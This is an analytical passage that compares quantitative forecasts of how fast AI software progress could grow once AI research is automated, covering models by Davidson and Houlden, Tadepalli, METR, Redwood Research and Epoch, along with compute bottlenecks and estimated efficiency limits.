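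Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the ranges in published research. Capability returns were above 1 in 85 percent of draws and efficiency returns in 56 percent. Both were above 1, producing a software intelligence explosion, in 49 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and come from past AI development. The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80 percent of draws. Explosions occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

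This model, however, has much the same problem as Davidson's in representing superhuman ability. Capability is still a share of the tasks that people do, and it approaches 100 percent without ever reaching it. Tadepalli says that studying what happens once AI research is fully automated would require a different model. If AI becomes better than the best human at some task, he counts the improvement as efficiency, because he treats an AI that does a task outstandingly well as equivalent to one that does it adequately and cheaply.

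He acknowledges that his objection to the standard model therefore still applies within each task, but considers the assumption easier to accept there than for research as a whole. The assumption is harmless for fixing a simple bug, but the Radford problem returns when the task is deciding which research direction to pursue, which draws on what forecasters call research taste. If a weak AI can attempt that decision at all, then under the equations enough copies of it can replace the best decision-maker in the field.

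The figure of 1.07 also omits most of what a superhuman system would add. Tadepalli defines efficiency to include improvements in quality, but his main measurement tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score, so it doesn't capture how far a system exceeds that score. The central estimate is so close to 1 that even a modest contribution from quality could change the share of draws in which progress accelerates.

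### Longer task lists

Letting the list of tasks grow might keep AI below 100 percent for a long time, but it doesn't necessarily add work beyond human ability. In a well-known model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, innovation keeps creating new tasks while the oldest ones disappear. People have an advantage over machines at the newest tasks, so employment can survive even if machines take over one old task after another. But people can do every new task in the model, and do most of them better than machines, so the model can't represent superhuman work.

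Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that innovation creates new tasks when work is examined closely enough. They divide work into "atomistic" tasks, which are close to the basic functions of the human brain. Prompt engineering, for example, is a seemingly new occupation that consists of deciding what output one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. Korinek and Suh conclude that innovation only recombines old tasks.

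This is probably the best defence of a fixed list, since it suggests that even a superhuman achievement would consist of steps already on the list. An AI that could do every step, fast enough and in enough copies, would then lack no capability. But the hard part is choosing which steps to take. A beginner could make any move in a chess champion's game, and both perform the task "choose the next move". A list that breaks the game into moves doesn't distinguish beginners from champions, and having a thousand beginners vote on each move wouldn't be enough to beat a champion.

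A modeller could instead add tasks that no person can do, but these would be hard to weight. Nobody earns wages for them, and the score would depend heavily on how many the modeller included. If all tasks had equal weight, an AI that could do only the human tasks would score 83 percent on a list of 100 human tasks and 20 superhuman ones, but 10 percent if the list had 900 superhuman tasks.

A more basic obstacle is that the production formulas in Davidson, Tadepalli, and Korinek and Suh all treat tasks as complements, so output is zero if any share of the list is left completely undone. That makes sense for a list of necessary work, since a factory that never receives any parts produces nothing. But if the list included tasks that nobody can do yet, the formulas would imply that today's economy produces nothing. Including superhuman tasks would require a different formula, in which they are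 optional and add to output once AI can do them.

Korinek and Suh's own model comes closer to an unbounded scale. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs for each one. An automation index marks the most complex task that machines can do, and it grows exponentially. In one version of the model, complexity has no maximum, so the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks but never reaches zero. For instance, if every tenfold rise in the index halves that share, a millionfold rise reduces it to a sixty-fourth of what it was.

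The index could keep rising through any number of orders of magnitude without representing superhuman capability, because Korinek and Suh assume that people can do every task, including the most complex. An endless list of tasks in their model therefore means that there is always something people can do and AI can't, which is nearly the opposite of superintelligence. Tadepalli's time horizon has a similar limitation. It can grow from hours to centuries, but it is measured by how long a person would take, so it can't measure a problem that no person could ever solve.

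The other version of Korinek and Suh's model has a maximum, since the human brain can do only so much computation. In their two AGI scenarios, machines reach it after 20 years or after five. The index can rise past the maximum, but the share of automated tasks then stays at 1 and output no longer depends on the index. Further automation can stop affecting output even sooner. Once machines can do so many tasks that labour is no longer scarcer than capital, output equals the sum of capital and labour, multiplied by a constant for technology. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, this happens when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91 percent. Tadepalli's laboratory stopped benefiting from capability at 90 percent for the same reason, as it had nine times as much AI labour as human labour.

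### A separate term for quality

The remaining option is to leave the task list unchanged and measure separately how well AI performs the tasks on it. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) moves in this direction. In his model, AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks. Productivity is not capped at the human level, so two systems that both perform every task can still differ in how productive they are. Jones uses the model to discuss superintelligence and to estimate what additional intelligence is worth.

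How much this helps depends on where productivity enters the equations. If it only multiplies the amount of AI labour, an AI that is 50 times as productive is once again the same as 50 AIs. To represent the exceptional researcher in the worked example, quality has to change which discoveries are possible. One way to write that is to replace the fixed totals of 70 and 100 with a variable for reach, q:

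discoveries = q × (1 − e^(−0.1x))

After 50 years of work, x makes almost no difference, because researchers have made 99.3 percent of the discoveries within their reach. Ten times as much labour would add less than 1 percent to the total, while a 10 percent increase in q would add 10 percent. An AI with a q of 150 would eventually make 50 discoveries that even the exceptional researcher could not, while the share of automated tasks stayed at 100 percent. In Cunningham and Shetty's original version, people can reach every apple on the tree. An agent that could do the same would already be at the end of the scale, so their model would also need a taller tree to represent an agent with greater reach.

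A term like q also changes what AI progress needs to sustain itself. In the software loop, r must be above 1, which is a condition on efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty instead set a condition on ability, that each doubling of an agent's time horizon must let it make improvements that more than double the next generation's horizon. This depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the reach of the current generation. If there are many, a small gain in ability leads to a large one, but if there are few, progress can stall however many copies are running.

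Researchers who add such a term have to estimate it. METR (2026), in a note on how AI might speed up its own development, identifies the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in the feedback loop. Researchers can look for data on that effect while people still work alongside AI and can serve as a comparison, but they would have to extrapolate the value of q for systems that surpass every human researcher.

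## How many orders of magnitude do models project after full automation?

Most forecasters who look past full automation estimate how far effective compute will rise, or how many years of ordinary AI progress will fit into one calendar year. They leave the quality of the resulting AI to a separate step. Their central estimates range from about two orders of magnitude to about six, but they did not all estimate the same quantity.

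### Davidson's estimates from 2023

Davidson forecast that superintelligence would probably follow AGI in less than a year, but he didn't say how many OOMs that would take, because his model doesn't specify the level of effective compute at which superintelligence begins. He reasoned that AGIs would multiply the labour going into software research more than tenfold, at a time when software was already doubling about once a year. He also expected AI to have been speeding up chip design and manufacturing for years by then, so physical compute would be growing quickly too.

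In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he did estimate how likely progress was to accelerate through software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. This requires r to be above 1 when AGI arrives. Data on image-recognition algorithms suggested an r of 2.9, but he lowered this to about 1, mainly because some of the past gains looked like one-offs and he expected returns to worsen before AGI. That gave even odds of acceleration from efficiency gains alone. He raised his estimate to 85 percent because AGIs would also make their successors more capable, then lowered it to 65 percent to allow for possible bottlenecks.

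If progress did accelerate, his median guess was that it would keep accelerating for 2 to 3 orders of magnitude. That range excludes the slower improvement that would follow.

Two or three orders of magnitude is less than later figures, but it is a lot in his own model. It amounts to 17 to 25 years of progress at the doubling time of two and a half years that he assumed for software.

### A simulation of the software explosion

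Two years later, Davidson and Tom Houlden replaced the guess with a simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The simulation starts when an AI company has fully automated its AI research. In the simulation, the company replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast, so its research labour rises 900-fold. From then on, its physical compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check for safety or legal risk.

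"Software" in this model covers every source of progress except additional compute, including data and fine-tuning. It doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. This measure converts quality into quantity, so it has the problems of any such conversion. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. The compute needed to train a system of a given ability halves every six months, but they count each halving as two doublings of software because a company can use the saved compute to train a better AI researcher.

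The core of the model is a rule for how long each doubling takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

This model adds a term, p, to the simple software loop. p is the number of times the speed of progress doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles. The middle estimate is 0.3, because researchers duplicate one another's work and need compute for experiments. A low p makes any acceleration or slowdown more gradual. Davidson's full 2023 model already included a similar penalty for parallel work.

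The other change to the simple loop is that r declines by the same amount with each doubling of software, hitting zero when software reaches its effective limits. This prevents the simpler loop's infinite growth, so even a strong explosion eventually slows.

Three inputs then matter besides p.

**The initial speed-up** is how much faster software progress becomes when the 900-fold increase in labour arrives. Five AI researchers surveyed estimated that overall AI progress would speed up 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5, which corresponds to about 10 for software. Their answers about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied 28. A standard research formula gives 15, because having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold and having each think 30 times as fast speeds it up another 5.5-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a middle value of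 8, lower than all three estimates, because weaker AIs will already have made some of the easy improvements.

**The returns, r,** are first set at 1.4, because computer-vision software became an estimated 2^1.4 times as efficient each time the number of researchers doubled. Doubling r to account for gains in capability gives 2.8, and adding improvements made after training gives about 4. The estimate then falls to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy improvements by moving to bigger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would worsen before 2030. Several of these steps are judgement calls, and any of the larger ones could move r across the threshold of 1.

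Davidson and Houlden estimate, largely by guesswork, that the distance to effective limits is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They call this distance a massive remaining uncertainty.

With every input at its middle value, the first doubling takes 11 days. Doublings shorten to about 9 days after five months, when r falls below 1, and lengthen to about 17 days by the end of the year. Software doubles about 35 times that year, which is almost nine years of software progress at the recent rate of four doublings a year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute have each supplied half of recent AI progress, so those nine years count as about four and a half years of AI progress.

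The next table shows how many years of AI progress happen in the first year under their rule, with one input changed at a time.

| Input | Low value | Middle value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2: 1.1 years | 8: 4.4 years | 32: 6.7 years |
| Returns, r | 0.4: 1.0 year | 1.2: 4.4 years | 3.6: 11 years |
| Distance to limits | 6 OOMs: 3.4 years | 11 OOMs: 4.4 years | 16 OOMs: 5.2 years |
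| Gains from parallel labour, p | 0.15: 4.3 years | 0.3: 4.4 years | 0.6: 4.5 years |

The returns, r, have the largest effect on total progress. At the high value of r, software reaches its limits within the year and stops improving, so the distance to those limits caps the total. When r is 1.2, that distance has little effect because progress slows long before software gets near the limits.

Davidson and Houlden also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the inputs at random from these ranges many times, and counted how often progress passed certain marks:

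| AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57 percent of runs | 41 percent |
| At least 10 years | 18 percent | 12 percent |

They round the first column to 60 and 20 percent and warn against taking more than one significant figure seriously. Three years of progress at tenfold a year is a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Chips contribute nothing in the model, so software has to provide the whole increase, which means six years of software progress in one year.

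Ten years of progress in one year is rarer because it requires software limits to be more than 10 OOMs away and r to stay favourable until software gets close to them. Davidson and Houlden rule out 30 years of progress in one year unless AI development changes fundamentally, because it would take 30 OOMs.

The chance of three years is fairly stable. It stays at 57 percent when developers must use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, and rises to 59 percent when AI speeds up research gradually over five years. The chance of ten years is much less stable. It rises to 32 percent in the gradual version, probably because that version uses a higher r and more distant limits. When Davidson raised the upper end of his range for the limits by 6 OOMs, the chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points and the chance of three hardly changed. The estimate of about 20 percent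 for ten years therefore depends heavily on the limits, which he and Houlden mostly guessed.

### What if compute keeps growing?

Kokotajlo objected that Davidson and Houlden's model holds compute fixed. He expected compute to grow two- to fourfold a year during an intelligence explosion, and he asked why they had left this growth out when they attribute half of recent progress to compute.

Davidson replied that if compute kept growing at its recent rate, it would directly add about half a year of progress each year, so a year that would have brought 4 years of progress would bring 4.5. More compute would also speed up software research, which might raise the gain to a full year. Kokotajlo thought this estimate was too low. He expected AI progress after full automation to be roughly proportional to compute, so ten times the compute would make it about eight times as fast.

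The two turned out to agree about speed. Davidson argued that a faster explosion also reaches diminishing returns sooner. With more compute, ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve, but progress would then slow, and the full year might bring only about 11 years of progress. The earlier table supports him, since raising the initial speed-up from 8 to 32 makes everything happen four times as fast but increases first-year progress only from 4.4 years to 6.7. Holding compute fixed therefore understates the speed of the first few months much more than the total progress for the year.

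Growing compute matters more if software can't sustain an explosion by itself. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson considers a world where r is below 1 and compute keeps growing exponentially. Progress is still faster than it is today, for two reasons. First, the number and quality of automated researchers grow with compute, and compute grows faster than a company's human staff. Second, better software still helps produce better software, and this feedback multiplies the speed-up by 1/(1 − r), which doubles it when r is 0.5.

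Davidson's quick best guesses imply that software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If the other half of progress comes from compute and continues at the same rate, overall AI progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast, or roughly 2 OOMs a year. Even without an explosion, the first three years after the automation of AI research could add about 6 OOMs.

### Six OOMs in a year

Ryan Greenblatt's median estimate is 6 orders of magnitude of software progress in the year after one AI company fully automates its research, provided that people try to go as fast as possible. He counts research as fully automated if removing all but five or ten of the people would slow it by less than 5 percent. The estimate appears in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

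Greenblatt also expresses the same forecast as around five years of overall AI progress, with each year worth about 15 times as much effective compute, or 1.2 OOMs. The essay doesn't derive the median from a simulation, so readers can't trace it to particular inputs as they can with Forethought's figures. Greenblatt calls the piece more speculative than his usual work.

His starting point is close to Davidson and Houlden's. He imagines 20,000 AIs thinking at 50 times human speed, which together do the work of a million researchers. Forethought illustrates its scenario with 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed, or 900,000 researchers. The higher total therefore doesn't come from assuming a much larger workforce.

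### METR's model without full automation

METR's simpler model, by Thomas Kwa, starts in January 2026, when he assumes that AI could already do a quarter to a half of AI research. The automated share, f, approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. Kwa wanted something easier to understand than the AI Futures Model, so he used 8 parameters where that model has 33. Software efficiency, S, grows at this rate:

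growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is human research labour and C is physical compute. L is divided by 1 − f because people concentrate on the tasks AI can't yet do. At 99 percent automation (f = 0.99), each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour as it would with no automation. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β determines how quickly further improvements become harder to find. With β between 0.3 and 1, a tenfold improvement in software cuts the growth produced by the same research by 50 to 90 percent.

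Kwa assumes that software initially improves fivefold a year and that, until 2029, compute grows 2.6-fold and human research labour doubles each year. After 2029, compute grows more slowly and labour grows by 10 percent a year. In most runs, AI becomes 1,000 to 10,000,000 times as efficient by 2035, a gain of 3 to 7 orders of magnitude, though elsewhere the same note gives 8 as the top of the range. Research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold.

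These totals cover about nine years, most of them before AI research is 99 percent automated. In the model, going from 50 to 99 percent automation takes 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute, so most of the growth in many runs happens before they reach 99 percent. Constant fivefold improvement each year would also produce about 6 OOMs by the start of 2035. The range of 3 to 7 OOMs is therefore compatible with software progress that never exceeds its 2026 pace, and in the lower runs progress slows.

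That is partly deliberate, because Kwa chose conservative assumptions and left out any separate gain from superhuman research taste. He presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not what happens afterward. He says takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development much more efficient.

### The projections side by side

Another well-known forecast, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, estimates how many years humans working without AI would need for each step, a unit that has no simple conversion into OOMs. The forecast is the research supplement to a published scenario of rapid AI progress. For the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every cognitive task, it gives 95 years of software work, with an 80 percent interval from 2.4 years to a million years. At half an OOM of software progress a year,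 95 years would come to about 47 OOMs, three times as far as Forethought's most distant limits. But human-only progress would slow as discoveries became harder, so these years can't all add as much progress as a recent year.

| Forecast | What AI has automated | Does physical compute grow? | Period | Projection | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | All cognitive work | Yes | AGI to superintelligence | Probably under a year | Calendar time |
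| *Takeoff speeds report* | All cognitive work | No | While software progress accelerates | 2 to 3, if it accelerates at all (65 percent) | OOMs of software |
| Forethought | AI research | No | One year | More than 3 (about 60 percent); more than 10 (about 20 percent) | Years of AI progress |
| Davidson's calculator | AI research | Yes, at a constant rate | Each year, without an explosion | 2.1 | Years of AI progress |
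| Redwood Research | AI research at one company | Not counted in the total | First year | About 6 | OOMs of effective compute, from software |
| METR | A rising share of AI research, never all | Yes, more slowly after 2029 | 2026 to 2035 | 3 to 7 in most runs | OOMs of software |
| AI 2027 | AI research, at a superhuman level | No, software work only | Last step to superintelligence | 95 | Years of human-only work |

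### How much is a year of progress worth?

Comparing forecasts in years with forecasts in OOMs requires an assumption about how much effective compute grows in an ordinary year. If it grows g-fold, a year equals log₁₀(g) OOMs, which is 1 OOM at tenfold growth and 1.18 at fifteenfold.

| Projection | If a year is worth 10 times | 13 times | 15 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress | 3.0 OOMs | 3.3 OOMs | 3.5 OOMs |
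| 10 years of progress | 10.0 OOMs | 11.1 OOMs | 11.8 OOMs |
| 2.5 OOMs | 2.5 years | 2.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 OOMs | 6.0 years | 5.4 years | 5.1 years |

The choice makes little difference over three years compared with the other uncertainties, but over ten years it changes effective compute by a factor of almost 60.

Estimates from 2026 fall between the two rates. METR's inputs are fivefold software progress and 2.6-fold compute growth, which multiply to 13-fold growth a year. The Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues gives a slightly lower figure of 11.25, with algorithms contributing a factor of three. The tenfold baseline from 2025 therefore still looks reasonable, if slightly low. The two estimates support it less strongly than their similar totals suggest, because Kwa describes METR's inputs as educated guesses and the estimates disagree about where the growth comes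 from.

That split affects how hard it is to speed up progress with software alone. Software provides 63 percent of the growth in Kwa's inputs and 45 percent in the DeepMind report's. To make three years of AI progress in one year with a fixed stock of chips, software would have to improve 4.8 times as fast as usual under Kwa's figures, 6.6 times as fast under the DeepMind report's, and 6 times as fast under Davidson and Houlden's equal split.

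Forecasters could also count AI's help twice. Greenblatt defines his five years of progress by what human researchers would have achieved without automation. But if AI could already do a quarter to a half of AI research in January 2026, as Kwa assumes, the 2026 growth rate includes some acceleration from AI. A forecaster who used that rate as the human baseline would overestimate how much progress each of the five years represents.

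### Where the forecasters really disagree

The Forethought and Redwood Research estimates differ mostly because they convert years of progress into OOMs at different rates. The middle inputs of the Forethought model give about 4.4 years of progress in the first year, or 4.4 OOMs at its rate of tenfold per year of progress. Greenblatt's five years come to 5.9 OOMs at his fifteenfold rate but only 5 at tenfold, so using the same rate for both removes more than half of the 1.5-OOM difference. This correction is approximate because changing the rate would also change other parts of the Forethought model. For example, 11 OOMs of remaining improvement would amount to 9.4 years of progress at the fifteenfold rate instead of 11.

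Davidson's own two estimates differ in substance as well as in what they measure. In the 2025 model, progress accelerates until r has fallen to 1, and the length of that phase has a simple formula:

OOMs of acceleration = distance to limits × (1 − 1/r)

An r of 1.2 and a distance of 11 OOMs give 1.8 OOMs, slightly below his 2023 range. But that range applied only if progress accelerated. Among the random draws in which r starts above 1, the median r is about 1.9 and the accelerating phase lasts about 5 OOMs, roughly twice as many as he projected in 2023. The chance of acceleration is only slightly lower, with r above 1 in 58 percent of the draws, compared with his earlier estimate of 65 percent.

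METR's figures differ from the others mainly because they cover a fixed calendar period that begins before full automation, so they don't contradict a forecast of 6 OOMs in the year after full automation. The forecasts still differ in how much they assume extra research labour speeds up progress. With middling values for Kwa's inputs, α is about 0.2, so reaching 99 percent automation multiplies the pace of research by only about 2.6. Davidson and Houlden start with 900 times as much labour and expect software progress to become about 8 times as fast. Part of this gap comes from the larger workforce, and part from their assumption that faster thinking helps much more than additional researchers do.

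The widest disagreement is over how long high returns can last. According to Forethought, the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue for more than one order of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden expect several, and they give about a 20 percent chance to an explosion faster than AI 2027's median scenario. These views depend on whether r starts above 1, how quickly it falls, and how much room for improvement remains when AI takes over AI research, so converting units would not reconcile them.

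## What could stop the growth early?

The disagreement over how long high returns can last is largely about two constraints. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and software can become only so efficient on any given hardware. Forethought's simulation includes a limit on efficiency, but its formula lets plentiful AI labour make up for scarce compute indefinitely. Its forecast of several years of progress in a single year therefore assumes that compute never becomes a hard bottleneck.

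### How a shortage of compute limits research

AI researchers usually can't tell whether a new algorithm works until they have trained a model with it, so a million brilliant researchers sharing one cluster of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

The CES formula, which gave the ceiling on GDP when machines were scarce, can describe this too. Let L be research labour and K the compute available for experiments, with both equal to 1 today. If they have equal weights, then:

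speed of software progress = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As with GDP, a negative ρ limits how fast progress can get. With K still at 1, progress can never be more than 0.5^(1/ρ) times as fast as today. That limit is 2 times today's speed when ρ is −1, about 6 times at −0.4 and about 30 times at −0.2.

| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
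| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

This ceiling on speed also lowers the total that software can gain in a given period. Improvements keep getting harder to find, and once extra labour stops helping, nothing offsets that. With the middle inputs of Forethought's simulation, each doubling of software would then take 19 percent longer than the last. After ten doublings, or about three orders of magnitude, progress would be 5.7 times slower, which cancels the maximum speed-up possible at ρ = −0.4.

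### Epoch's argument and Davidson's reply

Researchers at Epoch AI used a ρ of about −0.4 to argue that a software-only explosion would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. They knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrowed one for US manufacturing from the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at 0.7. This elasticity measures how strongly firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Since ρ = 1 − 1/σ, a σ below 1 means a negative ρ and a hard ceiling.

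Davidson quoted the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) but was unsure how Epoch got from ρ = −0.4 to less than one order of magnitude. One possible explanation uses r, which is proportional to how much extra labour adds to research. With equal weights on labour and compute, 1 percent more labour initially adds 0.5 percent to research. At ρ = −0.4, this falls to 0.28 percent once labour has grown tenfold, which lowers r by 43 percent. If r started below about 1.8, it would then be below 1, and progress would be slowing.

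Davidson objects more generally that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Economists often estimate ρ from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply it by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best instead of its median. Estimates of ρ over longer periods are closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs could reorganise in days or weeks.

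He also argues that experiments, not compute, are the scarce input. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability. This argument may not hold if only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, because better algorithms don't make those more numerous. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the stock of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. That is good evidence against a strict bottleneck but weaker evidence against a mild one, which growth in research staff over the same period could have offset.

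The argument he ranks among his most important starts from the maximum speed-up that unlimited labour could produce. After asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour, such as running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising all their code, he found a maximum below tenfold implausible and had some doubts about one below thirtyfold. He concluded that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute would rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. This reasoning depends on intuitions about the quantity in dispute.

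Davidson adds that values of ρ within his range give similar results early in an explosion. This is roughly true of how fast progress is, but not of whether it accelerates. In Forethought's simulation, research labour rises 900-fold at the start, which would make progress 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 30 times as fast at ρ = 0. But at ρ = −0.2, the same jump would cut r from 1.2 to about 0.5. Progress would then be fast but immediately begin to slow, unless better algorithms also let the chips run more useful experiments.

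### Slower and faster researchers

Greenblatt defends a high maximum speed by imagining a company with the same resources as OpenAI but a worse staff. Its researchers think a tenth as fast, and the best of them is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guesses that this company might progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, he argues, a company whose staff were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as OpenAI's best researcher, should progress perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI. It would be surprising if the gains from better researchers ran out at exactly the level companies have reached today.

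The CES formula does allow such a coincidence. At ρ = −0.4, a tenth of today's labour makes progress 4.1 times slower, but ten times today's labour makes it only 2.4 times faster. Greenblatt responds that in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom, compute for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become the bottleneck and compute's share of company budgets should have shrunk, but it grew.

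Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simple formula. The objection is weaker if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown by orders of magnitude. He also noted that researchers constantly ask for more compute, so a shortage of experiments already limits them. Greenblatt's slow researchers, by contrast, might not have had time to use the chips they had. Even so, Davidson considered the slow company the best argument against this version of the bottleneck, because its staff could presumably still use extra chips to automatically search many designs.

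### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ from AI companies' own choices. They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, then the slope of that response, σ, is high, and the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

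Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and implies no ceiling. When they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

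The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of an experiment rose. As each operation became cheaper, companies bought so many more that compute's share of their spending rose, as happens when inputs are substitutes. But training runs grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as happens when an input is hard to replace.

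Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis on smaller samples and with other measures of cost:

| Sample or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the σ estimate of 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it. This value corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and a maximum speed-up of about 300, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1.

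The data are even weaker than the small sample suggests. Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute from one press report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, so the data can't show how companies behave when it changes. Many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The study is more useful for identifying what the disagreement is about. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, compute may not be a serious bottleneck, but if the experiments must grow along with the largest models, it probably is.

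Later work has not settled this. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed and say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. Tadepalli's 49 percent doesn't help answer the question, because his model leaves out compute for experiments.

Estimates of r could also be too high for a period when compute is scarce. Chan and colleagues cite values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, taken from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). If r stayed that high and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But these values come from years when compute grew rapidly, and Davidson and Houlden lowered their own estimate because of this problem.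 The average of the three areas corresponds to an r of about 1.4. If growing compute accounted for half of that, r on fixed hardware would be about 0.7, and progress would slow down. Counting improvements made after initial training would raise r again.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the strength of the whole feedback loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In their model, progress can accelerate by itself if each one-point gain on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reported speed-ups that each point has added around 9 percent since coding agents launched, though this figure has been rising. They list several shortages that could weaken the loop as it grows, including shortages of compute for experiments,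 for training and for running AI researchers.

### Where the limit of 6 to 16 OOMs comes from

Effective limits would apply even if compute for experiments were unlimited. Forethought estimates the remaining room for improvement by comparing AI with the human brain and then considering how far learning could improve beyond the brain.

A person's learning over a lifetime takes roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, by one estimate. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10²⁸ FLOP to train and will match a human expert while using the same amount of compute to run. Its training would therefore be four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's learning. Because both numbers are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden widen this gap to between two and six orders of magnitude.

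Davidson estimated how far AI could surpass the human brain by interviewing people about possible improvements, asking them to guess the size of each, and having others review the results.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
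| Data of higher quality | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able than others | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest reduction in compute that Davidson and Houlden consider comes from applying a rule of thumb for language models to the brain. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of text per adjustable parameter. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. If the same rule applied to brains, a system trained on more data could match a brain using about 30,000 times less compute. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may follow a completely different rule.

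Multiplying all the low figures gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some items might overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match human learning gives the range of 6 to 16 OOMs.

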